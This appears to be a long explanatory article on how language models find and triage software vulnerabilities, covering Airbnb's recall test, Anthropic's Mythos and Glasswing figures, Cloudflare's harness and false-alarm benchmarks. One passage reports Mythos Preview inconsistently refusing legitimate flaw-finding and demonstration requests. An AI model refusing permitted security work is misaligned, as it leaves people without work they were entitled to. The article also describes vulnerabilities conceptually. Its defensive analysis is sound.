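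A standard static analysis rule misses this flaw because every line of `download_pdf` is correct. The function lacks a call to `require_owner`, and a general rule doesn't include that requirement. The shop's engineers could write their own rule to report any function that calls `load_invoice` without `require_owner`. That would catch this case, but it would also flag the accounts department's page, where staff may open any invoice, and it wouldn't cover orders, refunds or addresses, which may have checks with other names. Somebody would also have to think of the rule first. A language model can infer from the two sibling endpoints that only the owner should see an invoice, even though nobody has written that down.

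The hypothesis is that any customer can download any invoice by changing the number in the web address. To test it, the reviewer creates two accounts on a copy of the shop, gives the first an invoice, and requests the PDF while logged in as the second. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, built agents that accept this kind of flaw as real only if the attacker's response contains the victim's data, a baseline response doesn't, and the page is more than the site's empty frame. A response marked "success" isn't enough, because it might still contain an error message. If the second account can't get the invoice, there may be a check elsewhere, perhaps in `make_pdf` or in software that screens requests before they reach these functions.

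A reviewer that only reads code can wrongly judge it secure. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes image-handling code with a guard function that appeared to ensure that two colour formats matched before the program accessed memory. A language model read the code, agreed with the guard's logic and judged the code secure. However, a special branch in the guard accepted a "wildcard" format without comparing anything, so an attacker could get past the guard with a file in that format. Running the code on unusual formats can expose such a branch, because the result doesn't depend on how convincing the guard looks.

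In the last step, Airbnb's reviewers report each finding in a fixed format with the file, the line numbers, the code, an explanation and a suggested fix. They also rate its severity and their own confidence, and leave out findings with a confidence below 0.7.

### Airbnb's test on its own flaws

To measure recall, testers need code with real, known flaws. Public records list such flaws, but few of them depend on one company's own code, such as a missing call to an in-house access check. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri therefore used Airbnb's records, which covered flaws that outside researchers had reported for a reward, that hired security firms had found, and that Airbnb's own engineers had reported.

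Their method relies on a confirmed flaw being present just before the code change that fixed it and absent just after. They took the repository (the project's full set of files) as it was immediately before each fix, and had a language model with the flaw's description check that the flaw was visible there and gone afterwards. They kept the 49 cases with a clear answer. This filter may favour flaws that language models can easily recognise.

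They also wanted to test review at the point when a flaw enters the code. Programmers usually propose changes in a pull request, which colleagues review before it joins the main code. A language model searched the project's history for the pull request that had introduced each flaw, and one of the researchers checked its answer by hand. Some flaws did not come from a single pull request, for example because one change added faulty code in a switched-off feature and a later change switched the feature on. After excluding these, they had 40 pull requests.

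The reviewer received either a pull request or a repository. It wasn't given the flaw's description or told whether there was a flaw. It could read files, list folders and search file names for up to 60 turns, but it couldn't run anything, so it could check its hypotheses only by reading the code. A separate judge, GPT-5.5, compared the findings with the description and decided whether acting on them would have substantially fixed the known flaw. The discovery rate is the share of cases that passed this test.

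| Reviewer | Pull requests (40) | 95% confidence interval | Repositories (49) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 37.5–67.1% | 61.2% | 47.2–73.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 20.1–48.0% | 71.4% | 57.6–82.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 8.7–32.0% | 36.7% | 24.7–50.7% |

The intervals are wide because the samples are small. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri made seven comparisons, some of them between results before and after the instructions were automatically revised. With that many comparisons, one could look significant by luck, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by seven. Only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests met the stricter threshold (p = 0.001). They didn't test the gap on repositories between Sonnet 4.6, which found 35 flaws, and Opus 4.7, which found 18. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.0006 for that gap, so Opus 4.7 probably did do worse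 on both tasks. The data aren't enough to tell whether GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 4.6 is the better reviewer. Revising the instructions made no measurable difference.

Opus 4.7 scored low on pull requests partly because it opened no file and reported nothing in 12 of its 40 reviews. Most of these pull requests made small changes, such as altering one parameter or adding a feature switch, and access flaws often come in through such changes. In the shop, a pull request that adds the three lines of `download_pdf` looks harmless unless the reviewer opens the file and sees the sibling endpoints.

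All three models examined roughly twice as much, or more, when they audited repositories as when they reviewed pull requests. Opus 4.7 went from an average of 5.8 tool calls per review to 16.1, and Sonnet 4.6 from 25.3 to 45.6. The instructions also differed. For pull requests, Airbnb told the reviewer to report only newly introduced problems and to miss a theoretical issue rather than create noise, while the repository instructions required a full audit and included worked examples of flaws. The higher rates on repositories therefore don't show that finding flaws in a whole repository is easier. Reviewers also started from a fixed list of files, which Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri describe at one point as the modified files. If these were the files the fix changed, the reviewers had a strong hint about where to look, and a search without the list would probably find less.

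The review records show several ways a model can miss a flaw even after reading the right code. Sonnet 4.6 sometimes saw an access check on a neighbouring function and assumed it also covered the suspicious one. In another case, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both read code that let anyone trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user. Sonnet 4.6 called it an unconventional way to write the program, while GPT-5.5 worked out what an attacker could do with it.

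GPT-5.5 read a file containing a well-known unsafe way of loading data three times and reported nothing. This flaw can let an attacker run code on the server. Sonnet 4.6 caught it reliably. A static analysis rule would too, which is a good reason to keep such rules running even where a language model finds more flaws overall.

All three models consistently missed other kinds of flaw, including errors in business logic, ways to exhaust a server's resources, and outside libraries with published flaws. They also missed data that passed through many services before it became dangerous, and responses that exposed fields Airbnb considered internal. A reviewer can't learn from the code alone that a field is confidential, so even a better model would probably need a list of confidential fields.

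The evaluation measured only recall. Nobody checked whether findings that matched no known flaw were real, and false ones would not have lowered the discovery rate. In the nine repositories where the judge ruled that Sonnet 4.6 had missed the known flaw, the model reported an average of five other problems. In one of them, the known flaw exposed private messages at one endpoint, and Sonnet 4.6 reported missing access checks at five related endpoints. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri describe such findings as real, but they write in their limitations section that the evaluation can't assess the quality of extra findings.

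The results are also uncertain because the judge, GPT-5.5, graded its own findings along with those of its competitors, and nobody compared its verdicts with human ones at scale. Each result comes from a single run at a single company.

### Finding logic bugs

The missing invoice check is a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as cases where software conflicts with its invariants, the implicit rules that govern how it should work. The shop's invariant is that only the owner can open an invoice. In software testing, an oracle is a way of telling that something has gone wrong. Crashes work as an oracle for many memory errors, whatever the program is for, but the shop doesn't crash when it sends an invoice to the wrong customer.

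Anthropic tested four ways of using a language model to find such bugs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the test used 21 known bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression programs zstd (three) and Brotli (one). The model received the unfixed code and had to produce inputs that triggered the bug. A bug counted as found if an input gave different results in the fixed and unfixed versions.

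This grading method uses the code before and after a fix, as at Airbnb, but ordinary software can compare the two results, so no language model has to decide whether a finding matches. However, a model could trigger the difference by accident, especially as it had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each. The researchers assumed that a model that submitted a successful input had correctly understood the broken rule.

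In agentic code review, the model reads the code, forms hypotheses and tests them. In an informal correctness proof, it argues that the code obeys a rule, and a step that it can't justify points to a possible bug. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, and here the model helped to set it up. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and works out mathematically which values would send the program down each path. The researchers tried each method with the source code alone and again with the violated invariant supplied. The results for Claude Mythos 5 were:

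| Method | Bugs found from source code alone | Bugs found with the invariant supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution with a model's help | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 that the model spotted by reading |

When given the rule, the model nearly always found the violation, but it had difficulty working out which rule to check. This suggests that a company could improve its reviews by writing down the rules its software must follow. The benefit would probably be smaller than in the table, because the researchers supplied exactly the rule that the code broke, whereas a company would have to supply hundreds without knowing which mattered.

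The poor results for fuzzing and symbolic execution also make lucky inputs a less likely explanation for the other scores. The test contained only logic bugs, and Anthropic chose how to combine the techniques with its model, so the results don't show that the techniques are useless in general. Amazon Web Services makes nearly the opposite claim about Project C2, a bug finder that relies on mathematical proof. In iTnews' *AWS unveils new software bug finder*, the company says C2 found about 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects and finds bugs that language models miss. Both companies are praising products they sell, but Anthropic describes a test with a fixed set of bugs, while Amazon gives no comparison for its figures.

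A single system can also combine the strengths of both kinds of tool. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an agent that infers general properties the code should have, then uses ordinary testing software to search for inputs that violate them. For example, a sorting function's output should have as many items as its input. The agent found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas.

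Results improved quickly with newer models. In code review without the invariant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement could be memory, because the newer models' training data may have described the bugs. To check, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. Sonnet 5 seemed to recall three, but it claimed to remember invented bugs about as often.

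Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. Nine bugs are too few for a precise estimate, but the improvement looks real. Mythos 5.2 found ten of the 12 bugs that at least one model had recognised, so memory may have helped there. Airbnb's rates probably understate what the newest models could find, since its three reviewer models were all older than Mythos 5.2.

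The models also reported 316 other distinct bugs in these old versions of the software, with a language model again deciding which were real. The software's maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127.

In separate searches for unknown bugs, code review found a flaw in Caliptra, the part of a chip that is supposed to check that a computer's basic software is genuine. The flaw could let it run software it hadn't verified. Code review also found a flaw in macOS that could give an ordinary user full control of the computer. Informal proofs uncovered more than 100 bugs in the eBPF verifier, the part of Linux that checks whether small programs are safe to run inside the system's core. They also uncovered several dozen problems in the compiler for Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. One of these problems let code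 written entirely in Rust's safe subset read memory that the program had already released. The model can't have recalled these bugs from published reports, but we can't tell from these discoveries how many similar bugs it missed.

### The claims for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic had made much larger claims for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it at first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

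In their simple harness, the model first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file of constants would get a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5. The harness then gave each file, starting with the highest-rated, to a separate agent, along with a copy of the program to run and a short request to find a security flaw. A final agent read each report and judged whether the bug was real and important.

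One find was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services use. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices, and a table records which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The table uses the number 65,535 to mean that a block has no slice yet, but the counter that numbers the slices can also reach 65,535. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the program treats an empty position as part of a real slice and writes to memory it shouldn't. Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, and years of fuzzing had not exposed the problem. Carlini and colleagues don't consider this flaw critical and think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

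Carlini and colleagues consider another flaw more serious. It had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. An attacker could crash an OpenBSD machine remotely, but only by sending a number that met two apparently contradictory conditions. A sufficiently extreme number made the computer's subtraction overflow, which made both conditions true. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues add that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full search of a thousand runs cost nearly $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings.

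Most of the reported bugs involve memory errors, partly because these are easy to confirm. AddressSanitizer stops a program when it uses memory incorrectly, so a finding that triggers the tool is almost certainly real. When an earlier model, Opus 4.6, found 112 such bugs in Firefox, all of them proved genuine. That precision depended on both the model and the tool, so a reviewer looking for missing access checks, for which there is no equivalent tool, can't expect the same result.

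Later figures cover many more findings. According to OpenNET's *При помощи AI-модели Mythos выявлены 23 тысячи уязвимостей в открытом ПО*, Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. The reviewed findings were probably not a random sample, however. If Anthropic sent out the most promising ones first, a much smaller share of the other 21,000 could be real. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* pointed out that Anthropic had not published the false alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output.

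The model's severity ratings were less reliable than its findings. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts had given exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. But of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, outside reviewers kept only 1,094 (62.4%) at those levels, according to OpenNET. Of 27 findings with entries in the public catalogue of flaws, the model had rated eight critical, and only one kept that rating. In Temporal Server, for instance, the model described an attacker who could control other users' workflows, but the maintainers rated the flaw low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal password. A flaw's severity depends on how people install and use the program, which the source code often doesn't show.

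Root.cz's *Mythos odhalil 23 000 zranitelností v tisícovce projektů, tvrdí Anthropic* quotes Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used program curl, as calling the excitement about Mythos mainly marketing. Mythos had found one minor security flaw in curl, and he saw no evidence that it found notably more problems than earlier tools. But OpenNET reports that the developers of Firefox used it to find 271 flaws in one version, about ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier version. Projects differ in how many flaws they have left to find, so neither result shows how many Mythos would find in another project. The model's recall can't be calculated from these results either, because nobody knows how many flaws curl and Firefox still contain.

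### What the harness adds

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, tried Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why the company's first approach, asking an ordinary coding agent to find flaws in a repository, gave poor coverage. The agent follows one idea at a time. Cloudflare estimates that in a 100,000-line repository, it might usefully examine 0.1% of the places an attacker could target before its memory fills up. The harness then has to compress the agent's notes, and earlier findings may be lost.

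Cloudflare replaced this with a harness that divides the work. One agent reads the repository, describes its structure, entry points and trust boundaries, and lists tasks. About fifty agents then work in parallel, each looking for one type of flaw in one area, and they can compile and run code to test their ideas. Another agent tries to disprove each finding. Areas that received little attention go back on the list, and a further stage merges findings with the same cause.

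If the flaw is in code that several programs share, additional agents check whether an outsider's input can reach it in each program. A reachable flaw leads to new tasks in the affected program, and a final agent writes the report. Cloudflare considers the reachability check the most important stage, because a flaw that no attacker can reach may not need fixing soon.

Anthropic's harness was much simpler, but it also split the work by giving each agent one file. Both companies seem to have found that many narrow searches work better than a single broad one. Dahiya and colleagues found that written procedures also help. They had agents attack five running web applications without seeing the source code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 17 of 118 known flaws with a plain request and 36 when it also had professional testing tools. With the same tools and a detailed procedure for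 each type of flaw, it found 83. These totals come from the counts for each application, and the paper's abstract gives noticeably lower rates for the first two setups. The team works for SuperIntel, which develops such procedures, so an independent repetition would be useful.

False alarms remained a problem at Cloudflare. Models asked to find bugs reported them whether or not there were any, often hedged with words such as "possibly" or "in theory", and these hedged findings far outnumbered the solid ones. Code in C and C++, where programmers manage memory directly, produced more false alarms than code in safer languages. Mythos Preview did better than earlier models because it often supplied a working demonstration of the flaw. Other models found many of the same bugs but were less able to combine several minor ones into a serious attack.

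Cloudflare gives no error rates in its own account. OpenNET, relaying Anthropic's figures, reports that Cloudflare found more than 2,000 bugs, about 400 of them of high or critical severity, and judged the false positive rate better than that of human testers. That rate is compatible with a noisy initial search, because the harness is designed to over-report at first and later stages remove much of the noise.

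Mythos Preview also refused some legitimate requests, and did so inconsistently. It once declined to look for flaws in a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's setup. It found several serious memory bugs in another program but refused to write a demonstration. A company that relies on a model to review code needs to count refusals separately, or it may mistake code the model declined to examine for code with no flaws.

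### Measuring false alarms

The benchmark from Dahiya and colleagues measures false alarms. In its code-reading part, each model classified 150 separate functions in C, Java and Python as vulnerable or harmless and identified the type of any flaw it found. Judging from the counts, 78 functions were vulnerable and 72 were harmless. The last column below applies the measured rates to a more realistic case in which only 1% of functions are vulnerable.

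| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision if 1% are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 84.6% | 9.7% | 90.4% | 8.1% |
| Codex 5.3 | 82.1% | 15.3% | 85.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | 27.8% | 77.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4% | 33.3% | 70.7% | 2.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 36.1% | 73.2% | 2.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 43.1% | 69.9% | 2.1% |
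| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7% | 45.8% | 68.0% | 1.9% |

Dahiya and colleagues conclude that general models raise too many false alarms for professional use and that security work requires specialised ones. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion, because the specialised model at the top of the table is SuperIntel's own. Its lead over Codex 5.3 is small and could easily be chance: it raised seven false alarms on the 72 harmless functions, and Codex raised 11. If 1% of functions were flawed, more than nine in ten warnings from even SuperIntel's model would be false.

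The high false positive rates of the general models are harder to dismiss, but the task may explain much of them. A single function often doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is safe. For example, a C function might copy text into a fixed amount of memory without checking the text's length. This is dangerous if an outsider can supply text of any length, but harmless if all the code that calls the function checks the length first. A model given only the function has to guess. An agent can look up the calling code, and if it can run the program, it can test it with text that is too long.

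Materialize's *Finding Bugs using LLMs* describes using models to look for bugs in the company's own database software. In limited tests, Opus 4.7 found no more bugs than Opus 4.6 but raised fewer false alarms, because it read more of the surrounding code to confirm that a bug could really occur. It also processed far more text, which made each review more expensive.

Tests on single functions can also overstate how well a model reviews code, because the model doesn't have to decide where to look. At Airbnb, Opus 4.7 often failed at this step. Recall of 91% on functions already selected for review therefore doesn't contradict recall of 17.5% on pull requests.

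Instructions also affect how many flaws a model reports. In the benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 labelled 69% of all functions as vulnerable. At Airbnb, where the instructions for pull requests discouraged doubtful findings, it reported nothing in 74% of the reviews in which it missed the known flaw. The same model can raise too many alarms or too few, so a buyer should test it with the instructions they plan to use.

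A better test of false alarms would use Airbnb's data to run the reviewer on each repository just after the fix and count how often it still reports the flaw. According to Schneier on Security, independent researchers found that, among models similar to Mythos Preview, those that detect nearly every real bug also report plausible flaws in code that programmers have already fixed.

Static analysers make many mistakes too. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) tested two popular ones, CodeQL and Semgrep, on 1,080 pieces of code written by GPT-4o. Human reviewers had checked each piece for one particular type of flaw and found it in 39% of them. CodeQL had a recall of 34% and a precision of 67%, while Semgrep had a recall of 54% and a precision of 52%. These figures imply false positive rates of about 11% for CodeQL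 and 32% for Semgrep.

Semgrep raised false alarms about as often as GPT-5.4 did in SuperIntel's benchmark, and it caught a smaller share of the real flaws. CodeQL raised fewer false alarms than any general model did in that benchmark, but it missed two-thirds of the flaws. The two studies used different code, so this is only a rough comparison. When Firouzi and Ghafari counted only the warnings both analysers agreed on, precision rose to 76%, but recall fell to 30%.

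## Checking findings and getting flaws fixed

A reviewer's finding is only a candidate, because it may be false, or true but of no use to the people who maintain the program. The maintainers may already know about the flaw, attackers may be unable to reach it, or the program may be doing what its maintainers intended. Organisations that search for flaws on a large scale therefore put candidates through a series of filters, usually starting with those that take the least effort.

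### From candidate to release

The first filter removes duplicates. The web shop's missing ownership check might appear in one report as "any customer can download any invoice" and in another as "`download_pdf` lacks an access check". Software can group reports that point to the same lines, and a model can compare the descriptions. Somebody also has to compare the list with the flaws the maintainers already know about. Leftover duplicates waste time, but merging reports of different flaws can hide one of them. If the shop's order page lacks the same check, a report about it will look almost identical, but the page needs its own fix. Removing duplicates doesn't show whether the remaining findings are real.

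Next, a second model receives the finding and the code and tries to disprove the finding, as in Cloudflare's harness. For the invoice flaw, it would look for an ownership check that the first reviewer missed. If it finds one, it can point to the line, and a person can quickly confirm it. If it doesn't, the finding stands, but this is weak evidence that the flaw is real, because the second model may have made the same mistake as the first.

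Maaz and colleagues measured a similar filter. Their agent wrote 984 bug reports on Python packages. They checked 50 by hand and found that 56% described real bugs and 32% described real bugs worth reporting. Claude Opus 4.1, which had written the reports, then scored them all against criteria based on that review. Among the top-scoring reports, 86% described real bugs and 81% described real bugs worth reporting. A model can therefore help to put the better reports first even when it judges its own work, though these figures don't show how many real bugs received low scores.

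Running a test gives stronger evidence than reading the code. If one customer's account receives another customer's invoice, the access check is missing or broken, however sound the code looks. But a test may call an internal function with data that no outsider could send to it, in which case the bug is real but attackers can't exploit it. A test that finds nothing may be faulty. The agent built by Maaz and colleagues once wrote a test that passed only because the code around it suppressed every error. The agent noticed this on review, removed that code and found a bug.

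A test also can't show what a program is supposed to do. The same agent correctly reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function was using the older Julian calendar.

A person can spot a misleading test and judge whether the flaw matters. Maaz and colleagues had three experts examine each of their highest-priority bugs, for an average of an hour per bug, and dropped any that one of the experts was unsure about. They then checked the remaining bugs themselves. Outside experts still know less than maintainers about how people use the software. Help Net Security describes a flaw in MinIO, a data storage system, that Claude Mythos Preview rated critical and an outside security firm rated high. The maintainers settled on medium because an attacker would need to already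 have a powerful credential and could then only read data.

After this, the finder sends the maintainers a private report and normally gives them time to fix the flaw before publishing the details. A patch is better evidence than a reply, because it means the maintainers thought the problem was worth a change to the code, while a reply shows only that they have seen the report. But patches can be wrong. In NumPy, the agent correctly reported that a function sometimes returned negative numbers when it should have returned only positive ones, but its suggested fix was incorrect, and the researchers had to trace the real cause.

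A patch protects people only after the maintainers release a new version and users install it. Maintainers may also publish an advisory, which allows other software to warn anyone still running the old version. Staff at GitHub, a site that hosts code, check advisories before publishing them in its database. According to Help Net Security's *Vulnerability reports are arriving faster than GitHub can review them* (2026), many advisories were taking several weeks, and GitHub was receiving over 3,000 private vulnerability reports a week for most of May, compared with a few hundred in January. Installation is slow too. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), a Red Hat executive estimates that the largest American companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. Red Hat was launching a service to supply patches, so it had an interest in stressing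 the problem.

### Using a model to judge a static analyser's warnings

A language model can also filter the findings of a hand-built tool. *QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) describes a system in which the static analyser Semgrep searches the code and a language model judges only what Semgrep has flagged. The model receives the type of suspected flaw, its location and the source file. In a typical false alarm, a program converts a user's text to a whole number before pasting it into a database query. The query is safe because a number can't contain database commands. A pattern rule may flag it anyway, but a model can notice the conversion.

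If the model's answer doesn't arrive or is in the wrong format, the system keeps every warning in that batch. This happened in roughly 10 to 15 of about 122 batches, mainly because of network problems. The rule lets some false alarms through, but it prevents the system from discarding a warning about a real flaw because of a technical failure.

The test used 2,740 small Java programs from a public benchmark. Of these, 1,415 had a flaw and 1,325 only appeared to.

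| | Semgrep alone | Semgrep, then the model |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws reported | 1,273 | 1,233 |
| Real flaws missed | 142 | 182 |
| False alarms | 560 | 64 |
| Recall | 90.0% | 87.1% |
| Precision | 69.5% | 95.1% |
| False positive rate | 42.3% | 4.8% |

The model removed 89% of the false alarms but wrongly dismissed 40 real flaws. Judging by the rates for each category, 33 of those 40 were trust boundary violations, in which a program stores unchecked outside data where the rest of the program expects trustworthy data. Recall for these flaws fell from 81.9% to 42.2%. Ameen and colleagues suggest that such flaws depend on a program's design and security policy, which are harder to see in the code. In the other ten categories, the model removed 470 false alarms and dismissed only seven real flaws. A company could therefore keep most of the benefit by sending trust boundary warnings straight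 to a person.

As in any cascade, the second check can't recover the flaws the first one missed, and here the first one missed 142. The web shop's missing ownership check would go undetected for the same reason.

Results on real code would probably be worse. The test programs are synthetic and self-contained, and the answers are public, so the model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, may have seen them during training. Semgrep alone found 90% of the flaws here but only 54% in Firouzi and Ghafari's test. Even if the rates in the table held where only 1% of programs were flawed, precision would rise from about 2% to only 15%, and a person would still have to reject five or six false alarms for each real flaw.

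### What happened to Project Glasswing's findings

Anthropic publishes a dashboard that tracks its findings in open-source software through these filters. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it doesn't cover flaws that partner companies find and quietly fix in their own software. The May figures below come from Help Net Security and the November ones from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
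|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Findings that the firms confirmed | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |

The outside firms try to reproduce each issue, decide whether it is real and how severe, and write a report if they confirm it. They had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the rest are probably duplicates, but Anthropic also has many confirmed bugs that it hasn't had the capacity to report. It calls human triage and review "the rate limiting step". Another 3,225 reports, 63% of all reports sent, went straight to maintainers without the independent check.

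By November, maintainers had patched 12.4% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6.1% in May. The share of reports they had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%, and Anthropic notes that maintainers are receiving more security reports. Both shares could rise as maintainers work through the newer reports.

Anthropic also keeps a ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability data vendor VulnCheck, analysed it in the company's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger contained 7,349 entries on 2 November.

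| Status in the ledger | Findings | Share of ledger | Share of all 37,966 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported but not marked fixed | 4,866 | 66.2% | 12.8% |
| Not yet reported | 193 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Fixed | 217 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | 22.5% | 4.4% |
| Withdrawn | 419 | 5.7% | 1.1% |

Subtracting the duplicates and withdrawn findings leaves 5,276. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes these as validated, real and unique, but nobody independent had checked many of them. The 4,866 reported findings are 92.2% of the 5,276. The magazine gives this share as "almost 13%", but 12.8% is their share of all candidates. The 217 fixes are 4.1% of the 5,276 and 0.57% of all candidates, although the magazine gives the second share as less than 0.5%.

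VulnCheck emphasises that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates and only 15 fixes between early September and November. That count of fixes relies on the ledger's "fixed" label, which seems to miss many fixes. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noted in September that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. By November, the dashboard's count had risen by 208 to 629.

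So far, 12.4% of the reported flaws have a patch. This is a fairer measure of what maintainers have done than the share of all candidates fixed, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. This may mean that many of the flaws are hard to exploit. But the project aims to fix flaws before attackers use them, so a low number would also be a sign of success.

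### The dispute over the 94.2%

VulnCheck finds it odd that the true positive rate rose from 90.8% to 94.2% while more findings were marked as duplicates or withdrawn than were fixed. Much of the disagreement comes from what the rate measures. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines it as the share of findings reviewed by outside firms that were confirmed as real. That includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings. The latter are real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to address, for example because they consider that kind of attack outside the program's responsibility. So a finding can count as a true positive without giving the maintainers anything new or useful.

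According to the glossary, a "duplicate" in the ledger is a finding that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. This doesn't support VulnCheck's other suggestion, that duplicates increased because other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. In November, Anthropic discovered that many of the findings it had already reported were duplicates. Its first filter had evidently missed them, and some maintainers had received the same bug more than once. Delay does cause some overlap with other people's work, though. In September, Garrity found 18 cases in which the maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it.

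A stronger criticism, which also applied to the May figure, is that the firms have reviewed only a small share of the candidates (now 17%), and probably not a random sample. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms can make mistakes and considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although patches take a long time to appear.

Garrity found that Claude rated flaws as more severe than maintainers did. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Claude's ratings would therefore give maintainers little help in deciding which reports to handle first.

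### OSS Scanner and curl

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to open-source maintainers without human review. Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 suspected flaws, had manually reviewed about 6,000, and remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Maintainers who join receive regular scans, with instructions for reproducing each suspected flaw and sometimes a proposed patch. They can tell the scanner which inputs to distrust and how to rate severity. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that unvalidated findings have no mandatory 90-day publication deadline, and that Anthropic recommends the service only to teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

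Professional testers checked 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical. According to Anthropic, 85 met its criteria for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. The dashboard's definition would count the duplicates as true positives, giving a rate of 99%, but only 88% of the findings met the criteria for reporting. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports, including unreviewed ones, were as good as those written by people and sometimes better, especially when they included a working exploit.

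Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, has had a more mixed experience. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that his first report from Mythos covered 178,000 lines of code. It listed five supposedly confirmed flaws. According to Garrity, three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Some observers thought this showed how secure curl already was, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*. Stenberg dismissed the excitement about Mythos, but Sethi, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, quotes him as saying in the same post that AI-powered analysers are "significantly better" at finding flaws than any traditional analyser.

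OSS Scanner later found a much more serious flaw. Under unusual conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it with curl. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts, Stenberg calls it one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time. His team rated its severity high and fixed it in version 8.23.0. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) says they brought that release forward because of one significant flaw, presumably this one.

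After curl joined the service, Anthropic sent it 45 vulnerability reports on 5 November. VulnCheck gives an early count of the 34 that Stenberg had published by then: his team had decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and that six were vulnerabilities of low severity, while nine still awaited assessment. When the team had assessed all 45, the result was:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 |
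| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

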